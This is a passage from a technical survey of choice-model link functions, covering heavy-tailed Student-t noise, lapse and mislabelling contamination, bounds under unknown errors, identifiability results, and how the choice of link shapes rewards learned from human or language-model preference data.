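Koenker and Yoon generated choices from Student-t links and fitted three models to them. The table shows the average absolute difference between the fitted and true choice probabilities.

| Fitted link | True ν = 1 | True ν = 2 | True ν = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Cauchy | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Student-t, ν estimated | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

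Assuming too heavy a tail also causes errors. When the true link has six degrees of freedom, the Cauchy fit has an average error of 3.3 percentage points, two and a half times that of the probit fit. Estimating ν adds little error when the true link is Cauchy and is the most accurate option in the other two cases.

Krueger and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices among four options, using Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom. The quadratic loss, their measure of squared error, was 70.1 for the probit model, 2.2 for the robit and 4.2 for the generalised robit. The generalised model did somewhat worse than the simple one because it had to estimate the tails separately when they were all the same. They also compared elasticities, which give the percentage change in an option's probability when a feature changes by 1%. For one elasticity with a true value of 1.68, the probit estimate was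 1.60 and both robit estimates were 1.70. The probit estimate is only about 5% too low, so for someone who needs just that elasticity, using the wrong link would matter much less than the quadratic loss suggests.

Dubey and colleagues report a larger failure of Gaussian noise. They simulated households with a commuting distance and a choice among five types of neighbourhood, drawing the noise in both from a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The Student-t model's log-likelihood was 505 points higher than that of a nearly Gaussian model, and its estimates were off by 11.6% on average, compared with 88.9% for the nearly Gaussian model. With 12 degrees of freedom, the log-likelihood gain shrank to about 17 points, and the average errors were 11.4% for the Student-t model and 14.5% for the nearly Gaussian one.

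The 505 points include the benefit for commuting distances as well as for choices, since the log-likelihood covers both. The distances and choices share the same tail, but the analyst observes the distances directly. An extreme distance is very strong evidence against Gaussian noise, while a surprising choice of neighbourhood is much weaker evidence because it does not show how large the noise was.

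The Student-t model's flexibility makes its estimates less accurate, even when its assumptions are true. In another simulation by Dubey and colleagues, with 3,000 people per dataset, its estimates of the reward weights were off by an average of 14.8% with one degree of freedom and 16.9% with 12, compared with 4.9% for a Gaussian model fitted to Gaussian data. The Student-t model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true weights only 78% of the time.

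All these simulations used Student-t noise, so they show that analysts can recover rewards when the robit model is correct, but not that real choices have such noise.

### Fits to real choices

In 2018 Dubey and colleagues surveyed 1,542 people in Philadelphia, each of whom made eight choices between an electric car, a petrol car and no new car. The Student-t model, which was fitted to both these choices and each household's annual mileage, gained 200 points of log-likelihood over the Gaussian one with three fewer parameters. But in cross-validation, the two models' predictions for held-out respondents did not differ significantly.

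The two models did give different estimates for policy, and predictive accuracy cannot show which are right. Under the Student-t model, people would pay $212 for one more mile of range on a car with a 150-mile range, compared with $153 under the Gaussian model. For an hour less of charging time, they would pay $96 and $60, respectively.

Dubey and colleagues also argue that heavy-tailed models predict rare options better. In their example of car and bicycle commuting, a high-income commuter who is not a student has a reward gap of 2.4 in favour of the car. The probit model gives the bicycle a probability of 0.01, while a Student-t link with 0.1 degrees of freedom gives it 0.38. The higher figure is an improvement only if roughly 38% of such commuters cycle, and it is a serious error if only 1% do.

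Peyhardi obtained a much better fit with a Student-t model than with multinomial logit on a textbook dataset of 210 trips between Sydney and Melbourne by air, bus, car or train. The log-likelihood rose from −185.9 with logit to −142.0 with a Student-t model that had the car as the reference and 0.2 degrees of freedom. With any other reference, the best Student-t model reached at most −183.5. In the logit model, cost, household income and the size of the travelling party all influenced the choice. In the Student-t model with 0.45 degrees of freedom, where the estimates were more stable, only waiting time at the terminal had a significant effect.

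Peyhardi re-examined the data and found that everyone with the same set of waiting times made the same choice. All 22 people with waits of 69 for air, 35 for the bus and 34 for the train went by car. Everyone with the same bus and train waits but a different air wait flew, even when that wait was longer. Peyhardi concluded that these could not be real observations. A less drastic explanation, which would produce the same pattern, is that someone recorded the actual wait for the mode each traveller used and filled in default values for the rest. The waiting times would then depend on the choice, so they could not be used to explain it.

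In either case, the low number of degrees of freedom indicated a defect in the features rather than careless travellers. A Student-t link with ν near zero and very large reward weights behaves much like a lapse model. It rises steeply around a gap of zero and is almost flat elsewhere, so it fits any dataset in which a simple rule predicts nearly every choice and the exceptions can lie at any distance from the dividing line. Liu's 39 breathing observations have the same structure. A line almost separates the two outcomes, and the estimate of ν was about 0.11.

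The Sydney–Melbourne results also show that the link can change which features seem to matter. Odoom and Wang (2026), in *Consistent and Scalable Variable Selection with Robust Link Functions*, study this problem for datasets with very many candidate features. They fix the degrees of freedom and select features with a fast approximate sampler. They prove that the selection is consistent, meaning it converges on the correct set as data accumulate. They report that the Student-t link is more robust than the logistic and probit links in simulations and on genetic data.

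For London travel choices, Krueger and colleagues report that both robit models fit the data and predicted held-out choices substantially better than the probit model. The simple robit model estimated 2.23 degrees of freedom. The generalised model estimated 1.19 for cycling, which is close to a Cauchy, and 4.68 and 18.5 for the other two utility differences. Nearly all of the extreme noise was therefore in the cycling utility, which the simple model could not show because it uses one value for all three differences.

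### Slips or hidden reasons

The main objection to the robust reading of these models is that a low number of degrees of freedom need not mean that people make slips. Differences in taste can produce a heavy tail in a population where nobody errs. Suppose that each person follows a probit model with one feature, and that the weights on this feature vary between people as a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. When two options differ by x on the feature, the share of people who choose the one with less of it is

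Φ(−2x / √(1 + x²)).

This share is 7.9% at x = 1 and 2.5% at x = 5. It never falls below 2.3%, the share of people whose weight is negative and who are therefore choosing what they prefer. A probit model with a single weight for everyone, set to match the 7.9% at x = 1, predicts less than one such choice in a trillion at x = 5. A Cauchy model matched the same way predicts 1.6%. An analyst would prefer the Cauchy model by a wide margin and might conclude that people are error-prone.

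Unrecorded reasons, like the friend on the bus in the earlier example, become part of the noise and also make large values more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution.

Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that variation in tastes and variation in the noise are confounded, yet their Student-t model for electric cars has no random tastes, so its degrees-of-freedom parameter, ν, absorbs both. They let ν depend on the respondent's characteristics and read a low value as a sign of certainty, because the choices of someone with a low ν respond little to changes in the reward gap. This conflicts with the idea of slips, since a person who keeps choosing petrol cars however good the electric offer becomes is resolute under their interpretation but a source of outliers under the robust one.

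In the London study, Krueger and colleagues refitted their models with tastes that vary between people, which directly tests whether the heavy tails reflected differences in taste. In the simple robit model, the degrees of freedom barely changed, from 2.23 to 2.60. In the generalised model, the degrees of freedom for cycling rose from 1.19 to 20.5, which makes the noise almost Gaussian. Most of the apparent heavy-tailed noise for cycling therefore came from stable differences in taste between people.

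The value of 2.60 shows that random tastes did not remove the heavy tail entirely. The remainder may be due to slips, missing features, or variation in tastes that the assumed distribution cannot capture. For cycling, the robit model with common tastes had given low weight to choices that had low probability under the model, and many of these probably came from people who like or dislike cycling much more than the average traveller does.

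## Contaminated choice: lapses, flipped labels and arbitrary errors

A Student-t model treats a surprising choice as a large draw of the ordinary noise, while a contamination model attributes it to a separate error process. Huber introduced contamination models in 1964, for estimating the centre of a set of measurements. In Huber's model, the data come from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the model of interest, Q is an unknown distribution and ε is the contamination rate. For choices, P picks A over B with probability F(t), where t is the reward gap. Q covers whatever determines the record when preference does not, such as a coin flip, a swapped label or an attempt to rig the result. The less an analyst assumes about Q, the less the data reveal about the rewards.

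### Coin flips and swapped labels

If the errors are lapses, Q picks each option half the time, and the choice probability is

P(A over B) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)F(t).

Lapses keep every choice probability between ε/2 and 1 − ε/2, so an analyst who ignores them will underestimate large utility gaps far more than small ones. The table gives the gap this analyst would infer for a single pair when choosers follow a Bradley-Terry model with 10% lapses.

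| True gap | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the better option | 70.8% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Gap inferred by ignoring lapses | 0.89 | 2.28 | 2.82 | 2.94 |

Now suppose that people never lapse but faulty software reverses a fraction ρ of the records. The record shows A if the chooser took A and the software kept the label, or if the chooser took B and the software reversed it:

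P(A recorded) = (1 − ρ)F(t) + ρ(1 − F(t)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)F(t).

With ρ = ε/2, this is the lapse link. Lapses at a rate of 10% and independent flips at a rate of 5% give the same probabilities for every pair, because a coin flip has the same distribution as a genuine choice reversed half the time. Choice data alone therefore cannot distinguish the two.

A similar equivalence holds for larger menus. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) spreads lapses evenly over all J possible responses, so each receives ε/J. Mislabelling has the same effect if a wrong record is equally likely to show any of the other responses and the error rate is ε(J − 1)/J. With a 10% lapse rate and four options, this error rate is 7.5%.

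The distinction between lapses and flipped labels matters when cleaning the data. With a utility gap of 5, a logistic link, and either 10% lapses or 5% flips, a record that shows the worse option has about an 89% chance of being an error. The analyst should discard a lapse, because it carries no information about the chooser's preference, but can recover the true choice from a flipped label by reversing it.

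Statisticians and economists have used the flip link for other yes-or-no data. John Copas applied it to contaminated binary regression in 1988. Ten years later, Jerry Hausman, Jason Abrevaya and Fiona Scott-Morton gave the two kinds of error different rates in a study of survey reports about changing jobs. If a true "no" becomes a "yes" with probability a, and a true "yes" becomes a "no" with probability b, then

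P(yes recorded) = a + (1 − a − b)F(t).

The sum of a and b must be below 1 so that a stronger reason to say yes makes a recorded "yes" more likely. If "yes" in a comparison means that the person chose the option that appeared first, unequal values of a and b describe errors that favour one position on the screen.

### Lapses as unlimited noise

The lapse model is also a limiting case of a model with very noisy choices. Suppose that a fraction ε of choices have noise s times as large as the rest. The probability of choosing A is then

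(1 − ε)F(t) + εF(t/s).

As s grows, t/s goes to zero and F(t/s) goes to 1/2, which leaves the lapse link. The hidden noise level in the lapse model is either ordinary or infinite, whereas in the robit model it is drawn from a continuous range.

If s is large but finite, the probability of choosing the worse option eventually falls towards zero as the gap grows. With a Gaussian link, ε = 0.1 and s = 100, it is 4.8% at a gap of 5, 1.6% at a gap of 100 and 0.01% at a gap of 300. An analyst whose data contain no gaps above 10 would see an apparently constant floor of 5%.

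The lapse model has another limit that involves the rewards instead of the noise. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, use the lapse link for contests, where ε is the share of contests that luck alone decides. If the gaps between competitors are very large, every upset has a probability of ε/2 and every other result has a probability of 1 − ε/2. With v upsets in m contests, the log-likelihood is

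v ln(ε/2) + (m − v) ln(1 − ε/2).

When ε is below 1, the likelihood is highest for the ranking with the fewest upsets. An upset between neighbours counts as much as one between the top and bottom of the ranking, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model the top-to-bottom upset would count for far more.

### How common lapses are

Lapse rates have a long history in psychophysics, where experimenters measure how the chance of detecting a signal rises with its strength. The curve often levels off below 1. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) gives the example of an observer who sneezes or has a lapse of memory. Psychophysicists call the gap between this ceiling and 1 the lapse rate, so it equals ε/2 for coin-flip lapses.

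In an influential 2001 treatment of the subject, Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill warned that ignoring lapses can badly distort the other estimates and suggested restricting the rate to between 0 and 0.06, according to *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017), a study of human vision. For coin-flip lapses, this allows ε to reach 12%.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a lapse rate in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which trained software agents from people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. They assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human raters have a constant chance of error that does not shrink to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. This reasoning supports a floor on the probability of error, but not the specific floor of 5% that a 10% lapse rate implies. They fixed the rate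 in advance, and setting it too high exaggerates the rewards, as shown earlier.

Researchers also use such errors to test learning methods. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the same kind of training, replaces people with simulated teachers and reverses the teachers' preferences with a set probability. A 5% flip rate in *B-Pref* corresponds to the 10% of random responses that Christiano and colleagues assumed, because a random choice between two options is wrong half the time.

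Jerdee and Newman estimated the lapse rate instead of assuming it. They fitted it together with the scale of the rewards to 15 datasets: six from sports and games, three from human social hierarchies and six from animal ones. For the sports and games, the results were generally compatible with no lapses at all. For many of the social hierarchies, there was strong evidence of a rate above zero. (An upset between two captive hyenas need not be anyone's mistake. The model says only that rank did not decide the outcome.)

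Part of this contrast arises because sports tend to match competitors of similar strength, and a lapse rate is hard to estimate without lopsided pairs. Adding lapses and shrinking the rewards both move the win rates of close pairs towards one half, so either change can fit the data. On all 15 datasets, Jerdee and Newman's full model predicted a held-out 20% of contests at least as well as every alternative, within statistical uncertainty. But in sports and games, a version without lapses often did about as well.

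Modelling the choices of language models may also require a lapse rate. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) included one in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* because language models often refuse to choose between two options, especially in ethical dilemmas, and may say that they are picking at random. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 cities, 50 isotopes and 50 people whom a runaway car might hit.

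Lapses could not explain all the inconsistencies in the answers. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The lapse link cannot produce such a cycle because it still rises with the reward gap. Under such a link, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Chawla and colleagues tested this condition without assuming any particular link, and for nearly every model and task they found more violations than sampling noise could explain.

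They therefore fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings, each with its own lapse rate. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well on held-out pairs as a single ordering, with or without lapses. Its largest gains were on isotopes and moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues report the effective number of orderings rather than the lapse rates. This number equals one when a single ordering has all the weight, and in the moral dilemmas it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In their tests on artificial data with five true orderings, the method consistently underestimated the lapse rates, so the estimated lapse rates would be hard to interpret for the models with the most orderings.

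*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports lapse rates for four language models that judged other models' answers: 0.07 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.04 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.02 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate was 0.12 for the human ratings in PRISM, where Bakshi and colleagues counted the highest-rated of up to four answers as the choice. The tasks differed, so these figures do not establish that the model judges are more careful than people.

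The estimated lapse rates also depend on what else the choice model includes, such as position bias. GPT-4.1 nano tends to choose the answer that appears first, and counting all of this tendency as lapses raises its lapse rate from 0.04 to 0.48. If half of the comparisons show A first and half show B first, a judge who always takes the first answer will pick A half the time, just as if it were choosing at random. Chawla and colleagues pooled both orders in their main analysis, so their lapse rates may also include position bias.

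### Errors of unknown kind

An analyst who knows only how common errors are, and not what they look like, can still put limits on the rewards. Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived these limits in 1995, and Manski and Molinari (2008) restate them in *Skip Sequencing*, a paper on questionnaire design. Let p be the observed share of choices for A, c the share among choices that reflect preference, and q the share among errors. Huber's model gives

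p = (1 − ε)c + εq.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, c must lie between (p − ε)/(1 − ε) and p/(1 − ε), as well as between 0 and 1.

Suppose 80% of the recorded choices are for A and 10% of the records are errors. A's share of the error-free records is then 77.8% (0.7/0.9) if every error favoured A, and 88.9% (0.8/0.9) if every error favoured B. The table shows this range as Bradley-Terry reward gaps, alongside the results of other assumptions.

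| Assumption about errors | Clean share for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% coin flips | 83.3% | 1.61 |
| 10% errors of any kind, unrelated to preference | 77.8% to 88.9% | 1.25 to 2.08 |
| 10% errors of any kind, possibly related to preference | 70% to 90% | 0.85 to 2.20 |

The last two rows differ by Horowitz and Manski's distinction between contaminated and corrupted sampling. In contaminated sampling, whether a record is an error doesn't depend on the person's preference, as with random software faults, so the clean records are a fair sample of everyone's preferences. In corrupted sampling, errors may be concentrated among people with one preference, for example because the instructions confuse mainly the people who prefer B. If all of the errors are records that show A for people who prefer B, only 70% of people prefer A. If they are all records that show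 B for people who prefer A, the figure is 90%.

The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions. In a 1990 survey of older American men, 7.3% reported receiving help with bathing or showering. Manski and Molinari assumed that at most 25% of answers were wrong. The true share then lies between 0 and 9.7% under the contamination assumption, and between 0 and 32.3% under the corruption assumption.

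These ranges reflect ignorance about the errors, so collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow them. They are least informative for lopsided pairs, because once the observed share for A reaches 1 − ε, the clean share could be 100% and the reward gap has no upper limit.

Comparing more pairs can narrow the range of possible gaps, since the gaps must be consistent with one another. Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time, with 10% contamination of any kind in each pair. The 88% figure alone is consistent with a gap between A and C of 1.87 to 3.78. But that gap is the sum of the other two, each of which is at least 1.25, so it is at least 2.51.

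### When an adversary picks the comparisons

In Huber's model, errors occur at random, but someone who wants to change a ranking will target the comparisons that affect it most. In the Chatbot Arena example given earlier, two votes were enough to decide the leader. A limit on the total share of corrupted votes therefore gives little protection to any one option, and theorems about recovering a ranking usually limit corruption in the comparisons involving each option.

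Some limit of this kind is necessary even when every pair has so many votes that its win rate contains no sampling error. If an adversary can rewrite the win rates between one option and half of its opponents, the adversary can make the option look strong against one half and weak against the other. The same data could then come from a strong option whose results against the second half were rewritten or a weak option whose results against the first half were rewritten, so no method could tell which it was.

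In 2020, Arpit Agarwal and colleagues studied an adversary who knows the true Bradley-Terry rewards and can insert, delete or change comparisons. They characterized how much corruption still leaves the rewards identifiable and gave an algorithm that provably removes the corrupted comparisons under certain conditions. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (2024), Ma, Xu and colleagues object that early recovery guarantees depend on limits on how much an attacker can alter and which pairs the dataset compares, so they offer no defence against attackers who break these limits.

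Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024) give a later guarantee in *CURATRON*, a paper on cleaning preference data for language models. Their method starts from a table of win rates for every pair of answers and converts each win rate into log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each entry is then the difference between two rewards, so the table is a matrix of rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows. Arbitrary changes to a few entries break this pattern. The method uses robust principal component analysis to separate the table into a low-rank part and a part with few non-zero entries, then takes the ranking from the low-rank part.

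Nguyen and colleagues prove that this method recovers a nearly correct ranking in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the number of answers. The adversary can choose which entries to change and by how much, but must change fewer than n/(512μ²r) entries for each answer, where n is the number of answers, r is the rank and μ measures how unevenly the pattern is spread over the answers. This limit is proportional to n, as they say, but the constant is tiny. The Bradley-Terry model has r = 2, and μ is never below 1, so the limit is at most n/1,024. With 1,000 answers, the theorem does not cover even one corrupted entry per answer. The method does well in their experiments with heavier corruption, but the theorem does not explain why.

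### Errors that depend on the options

The lapse and flip links assume that errors are equally common in every comparison and do not favour either option. If annotators instead skim 10% of the time and choose the longer answer when they do, the longer of two equally good answers wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit turns this into a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of length. A lapse model with the correct rate of 10% increases this bias to 0.22, because it assumes that annotators who skim choose at random. The Horowitz-Manski range for the longer answer's share of clean choices is 50% to 61.1%, which includes the true value of 50% only as its lower limit.

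Errors can cause bias even when they favour neither option. Suppose annotators lapse 10% of the time on short answers but 40% of the time on long ones. If one long answer's utility is 2 higher than another's, the better answer wins 72.8% of the time. An analyst who assumes a 10% lapse rate throughout would rank the two answers correctly but underestimate differences between long answers, inferring a gap of 1.12 here instead of 2.

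*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect lapse rates to vary. In its model, larger incentives reduce the lapse rate and make choices more sensitive to the stimulus. If the same holds for annotators, a lapse rate estimated from a low-paid task will be too high for a task with higher stakes.

The ordinary noise can depend on the options as well. In a log of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that the stronger of two closely related language models wins more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their head-to-head votes, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. When two versions of the same model were compared, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. A constant lapse rate cannot produce this pattern, because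 it gives the same win rate to every pair with the same gap in scores. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that related models' answers share many quirks, which cancel out in a comparison and leave less noise.

Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). Without a tie button, many of these votes would probably be close to random, so the lapse rate would also vary with how similar the options are.

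It is less clear whether the sharper separation occurs in the data used to train reward models, which often comp​ares two answers from the same model. Bakshi and colleagues examined 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 when both summaries came from the same model. They do not regard this as confirmation. The effect nearly vanished in one half of the data, and among model-written summaries, more similar pairs had less decisive results, the opposite of the Arena pattern.

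Errors can also be specific to one option. Chawla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 14B which of two cities was larger. In the mixture of orderings fitted to its answers, the main ordering ranked Denver 41st of 50, but two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, ranked it third. Denver is the 19th largest US city. A model with a single ordering and random lapses would have to treat such answers as coin flips and assume the same error rate for every other city.

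## What choice data can reveal about rewards and noise

If 75% of people choose A over B, any link that rises steadily from 0 to 1 can fit that figure exactly. On the common scale used earlier, the reward gap is 1.08 under the probit link, 1.10 under the logistic and 1.27 under the Cauchy, and an analyst could draw a link that makes it 50. A single pair therefore reveals nothing about the rewards or the noise beyond which option people prefer. The data constrain the link only when some options appear in more than one pair, because otherwise any link can fit each pair with its own gap, even if there are a thousand pairs.

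### Three options and the additivity test

With a third option, C, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A link therefore predicts the third choice share from the other two:

P(A over C) = F(F⁻¹(P(A over B)) + F⁻¹(P(B over C))),

where F⁻¹ turns a choice share back into a reward gap. The prediction does not depend on the unit of reward, because stretching the reward axis stretches all three gaps equally.

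Suppose choices follow the logistic link, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, which is 1 higher than C's. Then A beats B 73.1% of the time, B beats C 73.1% of the time, and A beats C 88.1% of the time. An analyst who fits a different link to the first two shares predicts a different share for A over C.

| Fitted link | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|
| Probit | 0.891 |
| Logistic | 0.881 |
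| Logistic with 10% lapses | 0.866 |
| Cauchy | 0.837 |

The Cauchy prediction is off by 4.4 percentage points, which would be twice the standard error with about 360 comparisons of each pair. The probit prediction is off by only one point, so meeting the same standard would take about 9,000 comparisons of each pair. This helps explain why analysts can rarely choose between probit and logistic models from the data.

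A longer series of options reveals more of the link function. If each option in a series beats the next one 73.1% of the time, the options are equally spaced in reward, and one step can serve as the unit of reward. Comparing the first option with the third, fourth and fifth then gives the link function's value at reward differences of two, three and four steps.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that two random utility models allow exactly the same sets of pairwise choice shares only if one link is a stretched copy of the other. The result assumes that each model's noise is independent and identically distributed across options, and that each link is continuous and strictly increasing over the whole line. A gap in the first model can be converted into a choice share, and that share into a gap in the second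 model. If the models allow the same sets of shares, this conversion must take the sum of two gaps to the sum of their converted values, and the only continuous functions that do so multiply by a constant.

The theorem concerns all the choice shares a model could generate. A real dataset with a few options constrains the link at only a few points, and quite different links can fit those points.

### From the link back to the noise

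Pairwise choices determine the link up to scale, but usually not the noise on each option, because the link depends only on the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. For example, Gumbel noise, which has a long upper tail, gives the same distribution of differences as its mirror image, which has a long lower tail, so both give the logistic link. Yellott cites a 1964 construction by R. G. Laha of other noise distributions that give a logistic link, but their formulas are too complicated for anyone to propose them as a theory of choice.

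Gaussian noise is an exception, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference of two independent variables is Gaussian, both are Gaussian. According to Yellott, Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927.

Choices from menus of three remove most of the ambiguity. If an experiment records choices among three options and between every two of them, only Gumbel noise gives Luce's model. More generally, the full set of two-option and three-option choice probabilities determines the noise up to its location and scale if the noise's characteristic function is never zero, a condition that Gaussian, Student-t and Cauchy noise also satisfy. Yellott conjectured that this condition was unnecessary, then refuted the conjecture a year later in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (1978), which gives two rippled noise densities that no three-option experiment can distinguish,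 although larger menus would.

All of these results assume independent noise on each option. Adding the same random amount to every option's utility changes no choices, so choice data cannot reveal it.

Gumbel noise and its mirror image agree on every two-way comparison but can predict different choices from longer lists. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, imagine a shop with five pairs of running shoes whose rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2. The least attractive pair gets 7.6% of sales under Gumbel noise and 3.2% under the mirror image, while the most attractive gets 43.7% and 52.7%. They also found that the mirror image fitted all six standard datasets they tested better than Gumbel noise did. Someone who learns rewards from two-way comparisons and then predicts choices from a longer list is therefore relying on an assumption about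 the noise that two-way comparisons cannot test.

### Rewards when the link is unknown

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies the additivity argument to language models, where each answer cannot have its own free reward. Kallus assumes a single-index model, in which the choice probability depends on the prompt and the two answers only through their reward gap, and all comparisons share one link of unknown shape.

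Two different rewards, each with its own link, could both fit unlimited data if the gaps of one were an increasing function of the gaps of the other. Suppose every prompt has just two possible answers, and people choose the better one 60% of the time on one prompt, 75% on another and 90% on a third. The gaps could be 1, 2 and 3, or equally 1, 2 and 30, because the choices determine only the order of the gaps.

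Kallus's identification theorem gives conditions that rule this out:

- Prompts have at least three possible answers, and the data could include a comparison of any two of the three answers used in the argument.
- The comparisons are rich enough. Take any gap that occurs under a candidate reward and any sufficiently small second gap, such that their sum is also within range. Some prompt must have three answers whose successive gaps are these two numbers.
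- Reward gaps are bounded, and the comparisons cover the answers that the original language model would give.

Gaps add up within each such prompt, so the function that converts one reward's gaps into the other's must be additive, as in Yellott's proof, and is therefore a straight line through zero. Unlimited data then determine the reward up to one scale shared by all prompts and an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constants don't matter because people never compare answers to different prompts.

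A dataset that contains each prompt only once can still satisfy the first condition, because the theorem depends on which pairs could have been drawn, not on which ones were. The richness condition is more of an idealization, because it requires a continuous range of gaps, which no finite collection of prompts and answers can provide.

### How the link sets the size of rewards

If an analyst assumes a link function instead of learning it, the estimated reward sizes will depend heavily on which link they chose. The table shows the reward gap that each link implies for three choice shares, with all links scaled to the same slope at zero.

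| Link | 75% choose A | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 1.08 | 2.05 | 3.7 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.6 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 1.13 | 2.55 | none |
| Cauchy | 1.27 | 3.92 | 40 |

Under the lapse model, no finite gap can produce a 99% share because the link never rises above 95%. Under the Cauchy model a finite gap can, but its estimate is very sensitive to chance. If 98 of 100 people choose A, the estimated gap is 20, and if 99 do, it is 40. The logistic estimate rises only from 3.9 to 4.6 for the same change.

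The order of the rewards is enough for a developer who simply picks the highest-scoring answer, but training usually depends on their size too. A common aim is to maximize the average reward without letting the model's answers drift too far from those of a reference model. If the measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

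(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly the limit on drift restrains the model. As Kallus points out, once developers fix the total drift, doubling every reward has no effect, because β doubles too. The link still matters because it changes some gaps far more than others.

Take two equally common prompts, each with two answers that the reference model gives equally often. People prefer the better answer 75% of the time on the first prompt and 99% of the time on the second. Suppose the developer allows an average KL divergence of 0.2. The trained model then gives the better answer this often:

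| Link used to learn the reward | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic | 63% | 90% |
| Cauchy | 52% | 91% |

With the Cauchy reward, nearly all of the permitted drift goes to the second prompt, and the model hardly improves on the first, even though three-quarters of people agree about which answer to the first is better. With 10% lapses, the fitted gap on the second prompt grows without limit, and the improvement on the first shrinks to zero.

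### Heavy tails or lapses

Data on near-ties and moderate gaps cannot show which of these rewards is right. On the common scale, the probability of choosing the worse option at a gap of 5 is 0.079 under the Cauchy link and 0.053 with 10% lapses. At a gap of 8, both probabilities are 0.050. They differ clearly only at larger gaps. At a gap of 50, the probability is 0.008 under the Cauchy link and 0.05 with lapses.

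This comparison makes the models easier to tell apart by fixing the weight of the tail and the rate of lapses in advance. If both must be estimated, several options may not be enough to distinguish the models. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time, as before, but A beats C only 86.6% of the time. A logistic link with 10% lapses fits all three shares exactly, but so does a Student-t link with no lapses and between two and three degrees of freedom. Adding two more options, D and E, each one step further down, would help, because A would beat E 94% of the time under the lapse model and 96% under the Student-t model.

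A lopsided choice share alone gives no information about the noise's tail, because the analyst does not know how large the reward gap is. The analyst needs intermediate options to measure that gap without using the lopsided share, by adding up the smaller gaps between neighbouring options.

### A test for heavy tails

An observed feature can replace a chain of options if it sometimes takes extreme values. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* to test for heavy tails without fitting a choice model.

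Suppose that two options differ by x on a feature people like, such as a saving in price, and that the number of comparisons with a difference above x falls as x^(−a). If the noise is Student-t with ν degrees of freedom, the share of people who choose the worse option falls as x^(−ν), so the number of such choices at differences above x falls as x^(−(a + ν)). With Gaussian or Gumbel noise, this number falls faster than any power of x. With lapses, the share levels off at a constant, so the number falls as x^(−a), at the same rate as the number of comparisons.

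The test therefore uses only surprising choices. It takes the k largest values of x among them, subtracts the smallest of the k and divides by their range, so the result does not depend on the location or unit of x. It then compares how probable the resulting spacings are under a thin tail and under a range of heavy tails.

The test's main assumption is that the feature x has a power-law tail, because a thin-tailed feature almost never takes values extreme enough to reveal the noise. The test does not require a linear reward or noise of constant size, so a positive result has two possible explanations. The noise may be heavy-tailed, or people may respond to the logarithm of x, in which case ordinary logistic noise also produces a power law.

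In simulations, Ji and colleagues drew the main feature from a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. With 5,000 observations and the 50 most extreme surprising choices in each direction, the test detected heavy tails in 73% of samples with Cauchy noise and 47% of samples with Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom. The false-positive rate was 1% for normal noise and 6% for logistic noise, against a target of 5%. A conventional test of whether the noise is exactly logistic rejected logistic noise in 56% of the samples with normal noise. Those rejections were correct, but they did not show whether the tail was heavy.

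More data do not help much if k stays the same. With k at 50, the chance of detecting Cauchy noise in one direction is at most about 65% in this design, however large the sample. A larger k raises this limit but includes less extreme choices, for which the theory is less accurate.

Another limit, which no choice of k removes, is that a finite dataset can only show how the tail behaves over the range it covers. Conclusions beyond that range are extrapolation. Ji and colleagues constructed distributions that follow a power law up to a distant threshold and fall exponentially after it. These distributions are thin-tailed by definition, but with k at 25 the test classified them as heavy-tailed about 62% of the time, because the sample never reached the threshold.

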